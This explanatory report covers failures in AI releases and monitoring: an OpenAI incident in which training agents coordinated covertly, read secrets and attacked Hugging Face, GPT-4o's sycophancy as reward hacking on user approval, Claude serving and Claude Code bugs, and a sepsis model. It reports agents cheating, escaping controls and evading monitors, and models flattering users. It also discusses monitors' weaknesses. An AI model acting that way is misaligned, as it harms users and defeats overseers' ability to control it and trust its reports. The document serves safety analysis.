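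Under the 30-minute rule, a run should stop unless someone can show that the alert is wrong, whereas previously it continued unless someone found sufficient reason to stop it. If the same limits had applied to the security alert of 19 July, responders would have paused the runs by about 13:00. They actually started pausing them at 17:37, after the agents had read the 956 secrets at about 14:43.

The rule's effect on 27 June is less certain, because it depends on what counts as a false alarm. The alert was accurate, since agents were using a message board, but staff judged that it did not require a stop. A responder who considers such behaviour unimportant could still dismiss the alert as false. Fixed severity levels reduce this risk by defining in advance which behaviours matter.

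The delay caused by pausing a run may also affect these judgements. If each false alarm stopped a run for two hours, three a day would stop it for a quarter of the time. Responders would then be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. Human reviewers at Anthropic had dismissed some correct flags.

OpenAI's plan treats permission to restart as a separate decision. This matters because the company restarted its evaluations on 7 July without knowing what the models had learned. In the published plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who may approve a restart but does not name the role. After the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, it paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and set conditions for resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it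 designs its tests. AISI resumed most evaluations around the start of October, about two months after reporting its incident, whereas OpenAI had resumed two days after opening its own.

OpenAI acted more cautiously after the break-in. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

### Criticism of OpenAI's decisions

Mowshowitz considers the failure to pass on the sightings of the message board by far the most alarming part of the incident. He also points out that OpenAI wrote in its summary that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in the technical report published the same day. Only in the summary, then, does OpenAI accept that staff ought to have acted.

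He approves of most of the planned changes but thinks OpenAI focuses too much on preventing similar incidents. He argues that the models were already trying to cheat and that a company cannot count on removing every impossible task or security weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says it is prioritising more general methods. Its new escalation rules are also fairly general, since they would apply to any behaviour on the list, however the agents managed it.

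Other critics have focused on how much OpenAI disclosed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported such complaints within days of the announcement. Delangue asked the company to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged from the report that the company's monitoring had been inadequate, and noted that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were more troubled by the limits of the outside investigation than by the details of the attack. Because METR's work did not cover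 May, the June training or OpenAI's response, most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

Alabama's attorney general has since sent OpenAI a subpoena, and officials in other states have asked it to preserve documents. These inquiries could produce evidence that OpenAI would not have to provide in a voluntary review.

In October, a dispute also arose over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff involved in the investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their firings, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the company's escalation rules will work only if its staff believe they can report a problem without risking their jobs.

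### A less dependable signal

OpenAI's changes rely heavily on reasoning that people and monitors can read. In July 2025 the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended monitoring this reasoning to supplement other safety methods, but warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. It also asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect the monitoring. Mowshowitz fears that OpenAI's expanded monitoring could indirectly pressure models to hide their intentions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

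In December 2026 AISI reported that visible reasoning was becoming a less dependable signal. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can use its actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of new models before release, many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A recall figure measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, so companies will need to measure it again for each new model.

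Companies also need monitors that do not depend on reasoning text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes AI monitors working alongside traditional security and network monitoring. At OpenAI, the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary security tools, which detected unusual activity on the company's network without reading anything the agents had written.

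## A release approved over testers' doubts: GPT-4o in April 2025

The leaders who restarted OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026 had not heard about the agents' message board. In April 2025, by contrast, the people who approved the release of a ChatGPT update knew that some of their own testers had doubts about it. The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised weak ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the pursuit of human approval above all else. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

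### What a new version had to pass

OpenAI's postmortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the company's release process at the time. Engineers gave a pretrained model examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. They tested many small changes to this training separately and combined the promising ones into one candidate, which went through four kinds of checks.

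| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Experts' impressions after long use, known as "vibe checks" | Some said the model felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly requests from malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
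| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Users liked it |

The safety evaluations were the only formal release gate, since OpenAI describes no other test as able to block a launch. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results mainly to track progress. The expert testers could only give an opinion. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had some epistemic access but no causal power.

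OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. A simple test could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model consistently rates the plan higher when it is presented as the user's, it is flattering the user. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

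### Changes that looked good separately

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

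Changes that pass individually can fail when combined, as a small example with invented scores shows. In the example, the model can give a frank reply or a flattering one.

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Signals that favour agreement | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Total with a quarter of the weight on agreement | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| Total with half the weight on agreement | 0.65 | 0.70 |

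If a change moves a quarter of the weight to signals that favour agreement, the frank reply still scores higher than the flattering one. Training starts to favour flattery when those signals carry 40% of the weight. Two such changes tested separately each stay well below that threshold, but together they exceed it by putting half the weight on agreement.

Accounts differ on how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to conversations that users had liked. OpenAI says each change may have played a part, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

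### An A/B test scored by approval

OpenAI did test the combined model, so the interaction between changes doesn't fully explain why the fault reached users. It ran an A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The test compared ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These all measure how people react to replies, and a flattering model tends to get favourable reactions.

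Suppose users approve of 60% of the old version's replies. The new version is slightly less useful, which lowers approval by three percentage points, but its flattery raises approval by six, so the test shows 63%. With 10,000 rated replies for each version, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.7 points, so the improvement looks real. Adding users would not have helped here, as it can when a canary release is too small to reveal a fault. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely and made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new version was better.

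User ratings were part of both the model's training and its evaluation. If the model had learned to win approval without being more helpful, which is a form of reward hacking, it would have done well in both.

The test also gave little information about long-term effects. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy a flattering reply today and make a bad decision because of it next month. Usage figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, but either way, a rise in daily use is not clear evidence that a model is helping.

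Averages can also hide harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test with 10,000 people would include about seven of them, and if the flattery drew them back every day, they would look like satisfied users in the usage figures.

OpenAI had relied on user preference before. In August 2024, it said in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer a new GPT-4o update, but admitted that it was still working out how to measure and describe such changes in behaviour.

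### The decision to launch

Employees called the winning candidate "HH". Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH's replies contained too much praise and too many attempts to prolong the conversation.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific suspicion it could have tested before launch.

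OpenAI considered holding back the update over testers' subjective doubts, but launched it after good results in automated evaluations and A/B tests. It now calls this decision "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting those results overrule the testers.

There is a reasonable case for the original decision. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in his newsletter, Interconnects AI, that models often feel odd during development, that it is hard to say what is wrong with them, and that relying on such impressions "feels risky". Testers may also have different tastes from the public. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in early 2026, a small group of users begged the company to keep it (Fortune, 2026).

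The April release became well known because the testers' doubts proved justified, so it may make them look more reliable than they are. OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of their warnings were correct.

The share of testers' warnings that are correct could be low. If five of every 100 updates had a serious behavioural fault, and testers doubted four of those five but also about 30 of the 95 sound ones, only about 12% of their warnings would be correct. A company that cancelled every doubted update would block about 30 sound ones to stop four faulty ones. Users would miss any improvements in those 30, such as better answers in mathematics or science.

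But OpenAI could also have delayed the update while it looked for the cause. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year. At the rate in the example, testers would have had doubts about fewer than two of them, so an extra week of testing for each doubtful update would have delayed releases by less than two weeks a year in total. Testers could have supplied the conversations that bothered them, and engineers could have turned those into an evaluation.

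The good results also gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss the testers' doubts. Coding scores do not measure flattery, and a flattering model is at least as likely as a sound one to do well on a test of approval. The testers' impression was weak evidence, but it was the only evidence OpenAI had about flattery. A vague doubt should therefore be enough to delay a release when no evaluation covers what worries the testers, though cancelling the release would require stronger evidence.

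### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The release notes mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved its intelligence and personality. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential.

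OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The change was quick because it required no training, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a later model, notes that system prompts affect replies less than training does. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that Altman said on Tuesday the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

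The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The March version remained the default until later updates replaced it.

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases suggest that removing HH did not end the danger to vulnerable users. They do not measure the harm from the April update, which was live for only a few days, and they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

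### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

When training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. An A/B test can therefore detect sycophancy if someone scores the replies for it instead of counting approval.

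OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scorer recognises, and these figures may overstate the improvement. Outside tests also suggest that GPT-5 was safer, though they examined a different property. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation.

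OpenAI then widened its checks. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update and created new evaluations. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says the standard review before release now covers mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It also reports measurements of harmful replies during A/B tests, but the error bars are wide because such replies are rare and the tests are small.

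OpenAI did not always stop a release when these checks found a regression. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies 94.5% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the version it replaced. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the failure rate on those conversations rose from 1.4% to 5.5%. The A/B test also pointed to a regression, with low confidence. OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate further. The model still scored much better than the August 2025 version, which had scored 68.8%.

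OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that, in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke the company's safety policies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. An experiment with real users showed no increase in harmful replies, and OpenAI released the model. The simulations exaggerate how often such failures occur, but an experiment with real users can easily miss an increase in rare failures. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy between the two results after launch.

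OpenAI has meanwhile published fewer measurements of sycophancy. Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a sycophancy score, and the August 2026 card has no section on the subject. All three report on emotional reliance, but that is a separate problem, since a model can overpraise a business plan without encouraging emotional attachment. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally.

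The commercial pressure to please users has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also told users that it had considered their preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

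OpenAI has kept part of its promise about announcements. Its release notes list several later changes to tone, including one in March 2026 that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". The entry for a June 2025 voice update listed known limitations, but most later entries on personality have not. Also in June 2025, the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, according to the same notes. That fault also passed the checks before release, but OpenAI already had a monitor for it.

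By September 2026 OpenAI had added alignment evaluations that can block a model before staff begin using it, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These evaluations were part of the controls that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often OpenAI's checks have stopped a model, because blocked launches never appear in its release notes.

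## Faults introduced after release: Claude in 2025 and 2026

A model's answers can get worse after it passes its release checks, even if nobody changes its weights. The answers also depend on software that adds a system prompt and settings, sends each request to a server, runs the calculation on a particular kind of chip, and picks each token from the model's probabilities. A fault in any of these steps can spoil an answer.

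*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. Amazon researchers ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in a popular serving program, and it scored 18% on their tests, against 57% for the uncompressed model. The loss was much smaller when they spot-checked the same compressed model in a different program, which pointed to a bug in the first program.

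Anthropic has described two periods in which faults introduced after release reached users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers bugs in the software that runs the Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

### Three bugs in August 2025

On 5 August 2025 some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and short requests got worse answers there. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

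The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got a series of poor answers while most noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who wrote in English could get replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

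The third bug also affected how the software picks tokens. Claude's software normally chooses at random among the likely next tokens and ignores the very unlikely ones. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and three wrong answers 5%, 3% and 2%. If the software loses the top candidate, it has to choose one of the wrong answers.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software was dropping the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most probable, so engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had been hiding another fault, in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This fault sometimes made a fast, approximate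 method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. It occurred only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Turning on debugging tools could change its behaviour, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

| Fault | Introduced | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | During an investigation opened in late August | Fix deployed 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September |
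| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | By 4 September on Haiku 3.5, by 12 September on Opus 3 | 4 and 12 September |

Anthropic may have removed the corruption from one model before it understood the cause. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of an official notice, dates a fault in Claude Opus 4.1 from the evening of 25 August to the early hours of 28 August. Anthropic ended the fault by rolling back an update to its serving software. The dates match those of the corruption bug on Opus, but the bug continued to affect Sonnet 4 users for another five days.

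To avoid the compiler fault, Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which was no longer much slower. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the earlier change there anyway.

### How many questions it takes to see a small fault

Suppose Sonnet 4 gets 80% of test questions right on the correct servers and 70% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, average accuracy falls by 0.8% of ten points, so a test has to be precise enough to detect a drop from 80% to 79.92%.

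A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, called the test's power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic nine months before the faults began, gives a formula for the number of questions. If the old and new versions answer separate sets of questions, it comes to roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

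Here *n* is the number of questions for each version, *p* is the accuracy and *d* is the fall in accuracy to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many questions.

| What the test covers | Fall in accuracy | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 0.08 points | 3.9 million |
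| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 1.6 points | 9,800 |
| Short requests on the wrong servers only | 10 points | 250 |

A score of 70% varies more by chance than a score of 80%, and accounting for this raises the last figure to about 290. With either figure, a few hundred questions sent directly to the wrong servers would have revealed a fault that was barely detectable with millions of questions spread over all traffic.

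Testing each group of servers separately increases the number of false alarms. With 20 groups tested once a day at the 5% level, engineers would get one false alarm a day on average. Tightening the level to 0.25% would reduce that to one every 20 days, but each group would then need about 550 questions. The total would be 11,000 questions a day, still far fewer than 3.9 million.

The test questions must also resemble the requests that go wrong. Engineers who tested the million-token servers only with very long documents might have missed the fault, because it appeared when those servers received short requests. Grouping results by server would not isolate the compiler fault either, because that fault depended on the model and on how many requests the chip was processing at once.

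Engineers need fewer questions if they give both versions the same ones and look only at those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.3 points this way with about 20,000 questions. When they ran an unchanged model twice, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong because of rounding differences. With that much noise, detecting a fall of 0.08 points would still take about 160,000 questions. Claude usually picks tokens at random, so its answers vary more between runs and detecting the same fall would take even more questions.

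Asking each question repeatedly and averaging the scores reduces that kind of noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging 36 answers per question instead of using one can reveal a difference about a quarter as large.

Many evaluation teams also underestimate the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. If a team's standard error is half its true size, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time will give one in about a third of comparisons where nothing has changed.

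### Why the 2025 checks missed the bugs

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and it tried changes on canary groups before a full release. It has since said that it depended too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault may not lower its score. For example, if a corrupted token breaks a line of code, Claude may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test, though the user waits longer and pays for more tokens.

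Spot checks can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers and an engineer reads 100 random replies, there is a 45% chance that none of them came from those servers. Even a misrouted request may get a good answer. A canary release can also miss a fault that affects few of the requests in the canary group.

The change of 29 August, a routine adjustment to load balancing, also did not alter the model. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. Anthropic said it had no clear way to link the complaints to particular recent changes.

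Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers who heard that Claude had become unreliable often could not examine the conversation, so they had no prompt to reproduce the fault with.

A user can get round this by sharing the conversation. In a later case, users gave feedback IDs to Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. Cherny read five transcripts and found that Claude had made up facts, such as a software version number, on turns where it had written no reasoning. The turns with long reasoning were correct. The users had already set the reasoning effort to high, so Cherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. The transcripts cannot show how common the fault was, because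 people rarely submit conversations that went well.

Anthropic can run some checks without access to private conversations. It now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. In 2025 it also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, with its own test questions. These evaluations follow the same route as real requests, so they can catch faults that arise after release.

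### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next round of complaints had different causes. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that lowered the quality of its work. All three were to the layer around the model, which includes a system prompt, tools, and software that decides which parts of a conversation the model sees.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced Claude's default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but accepted this in exchange for much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored high effort. Its tests had measured the average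 loss correctly, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Claude Code also caches the processed conversation for a limited time. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the system has to process everything again, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

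Suppose Claude decides not to rename a database field because another program uses it. When the user returns from lunch, Claude's edits are still in the conversation but its reasoning has been deleted, so it may rename the field after all. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance faster than expected.

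This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so short tests missed it. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

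The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss in performance. When the company investigated the complaints, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. On one of them, the instruction lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

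A 3% fall is not especially hard to detect. Miller calculates that about 1,000 questions are enough to find a three-point difference under favourable conditions, with both versions answering the same questions. The original tests probably missed the fall because they did not measure the skills that the instruction harmed. But running 20 evaluations at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic gave no error bars for the 3%, but the fall appeared in two models on the same evaluation, which makes a chance result less likely, and removing one sentence from a prompt was a small change.

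### Complaints as a detector

In both years users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. Users collectively try far more combinations of tasks, hardware and settings than a test suite can, and each person knows what they wanted from the answer. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users whose detailed reports helped the company isolate the bugs.

An example with invented numbers shows why Anthropic still took weeks to act. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and one in 10,000 normally leads to a complaint, or 100 a day. Misrouted requests lead to complaints ten times as often. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the daily total rises to about 107, which nobody would notice because the count normally varies by about ten from day to day. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to about 244, and the problem is obvious. Similarly, the reports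 Anthropic received in early August looked like normal variation, then spiked at the end of the month.

A rise in complaints also does not show what caused it. People complain more when a price goes up or when they read that others are complaining. In both 2025 and 2026, several faults overlapped, each affecting different users on different dates, so users' reports contradicted each other.

Detailed evidence from users is more helpful than a count, but it can also mislead. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, replied that a recent change hid the reasoning without reducing it,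 so transcripts saved on a user's computer would wrongly suggest that Claude had stopped reasoning. That change does not explain the shift towards immediate editing, because Claude's edits remained visible. Cherny also defended the choice of medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic soon reversed it.

Estimates of the damage varied widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the chief executive of the security company TrustedSec put the fall in Claude's code quality at 47%, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's 3% figure measured something narrower, the effect of one instruction on one evaluation. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a typical user lost.

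According to Nolan, Anthropic's early replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers felt "gaslit" and cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected the company was saving computing power, which it denied. A company that relies on users to find faults has a practical reason to take their reports seriously, because users who feel dismissed may leave without sending the transcript that would have identified the bug. Willison (2026) concluded after the April postmortem that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

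Complaints are least useful when no person reads the output. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a programmer working with Claude can notice and correct a drop in quality, but in an automated pipeline the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later. The user was discussing how Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, with the switch visible only in detailed logs. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention this switching.

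Customers who run such pipelines can monitor a model themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. If the average probabilities shift by more than chance would explain, something has changed. The test costs 14 cents a year at the prices of one OpenAI model, and in experiments it could detect a single step of extra training. Over four months, the researchers monitored 189 live services and found more than 30 likely changes.

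The method can show that a model has changed but not whether it has got worse, and it works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through one large gateway did so. The method would also have been poorly suited to detecting the faults in Claude. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, only about six of a month's hourly checks would have reached a wrong server, too few to change the average much. A check on the model alone would also miss a fault in Claude Code.

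### What the 2025 repairs covered

Anthropic's September 2025 promises mainly concerned the software that runs its models, but the 2026 faults were in the product built around those models.

| Promise in 2025 | Experience in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions | Evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults; a wider set later exposed the brevity instruction |
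| Continuous evaluation of live systems | Anthropic could immediately rule out the serving software, but the faults were in Claude Code |
| Better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy | The investigation began in early March, and the last fault ended on 20 April |

Anthropic quickly ruled out the serving software as the cause, which suggests that its checks there had improved. But a continuous evaluation that sends questions straight to the model bypasses Claude Code's system prompt and its handling of old sessions. To catch the caching bug, a test would have had to start a session in the public version, leave it idle for over an hour, and then continue for several turns.

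Anthropic's new promises address the product more directly. More staff will use the exact version customers have. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will test the effect of each line. Changes that might make Claude less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period for problems to emerge. These measures would probably have caught the brevity instruction. A waiting period would have helped with the caching bug only if someone on the public version had returned to an idle session and reported what happened.

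Anthropic knowingly accepted a small loss of quality when it lowered the default reasoning effort, so better tests alone would not have prevented that change. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but Anthropic deliberately gave users who kept the default setting in March less reasoning for the same subscription. The company announced the change inside the program, so users had a chance to reverse it.

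Two days after Anthropic withdrew the brevity instruction, another fault affected customers of the API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. *Incident History*, a copy of Anthropic's status reports, records that some replies in structured formats were of lower quality for about ten hours on 22 and 23 April. Programs request these formats when they need answers in fixed fields that other software can read. Requests for ordinary text were unaffected, so tests limited to such requests would not have detected the fault.

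## A model run by someone other than its maker: the Epic sepsis alert

Companies that build on Claude can report a fault, but only Anthropic can repair it. American hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model depended on its supplier in a similar way. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

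Hospitals received the model as part of their records software. It ran in the background and used each patient's record to score them from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The software could alert staff if the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic had fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. It was a logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk.

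CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (Aquino, 2019) describes a hospital that had just begun using the Epic alert. The hospital's earlier alert relied on general signs of inflammation, and almost everyone who came in set it off. A doctor there said that everybody got "pop-up fatigue". Epic's own figures for the new tool looked better, with 16% of alerts correct at a low threshold and 50% at a threshold ten times higher.

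### The test at Michigan Medicine

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They called it the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. By then, 170 Epic customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, were using the model.

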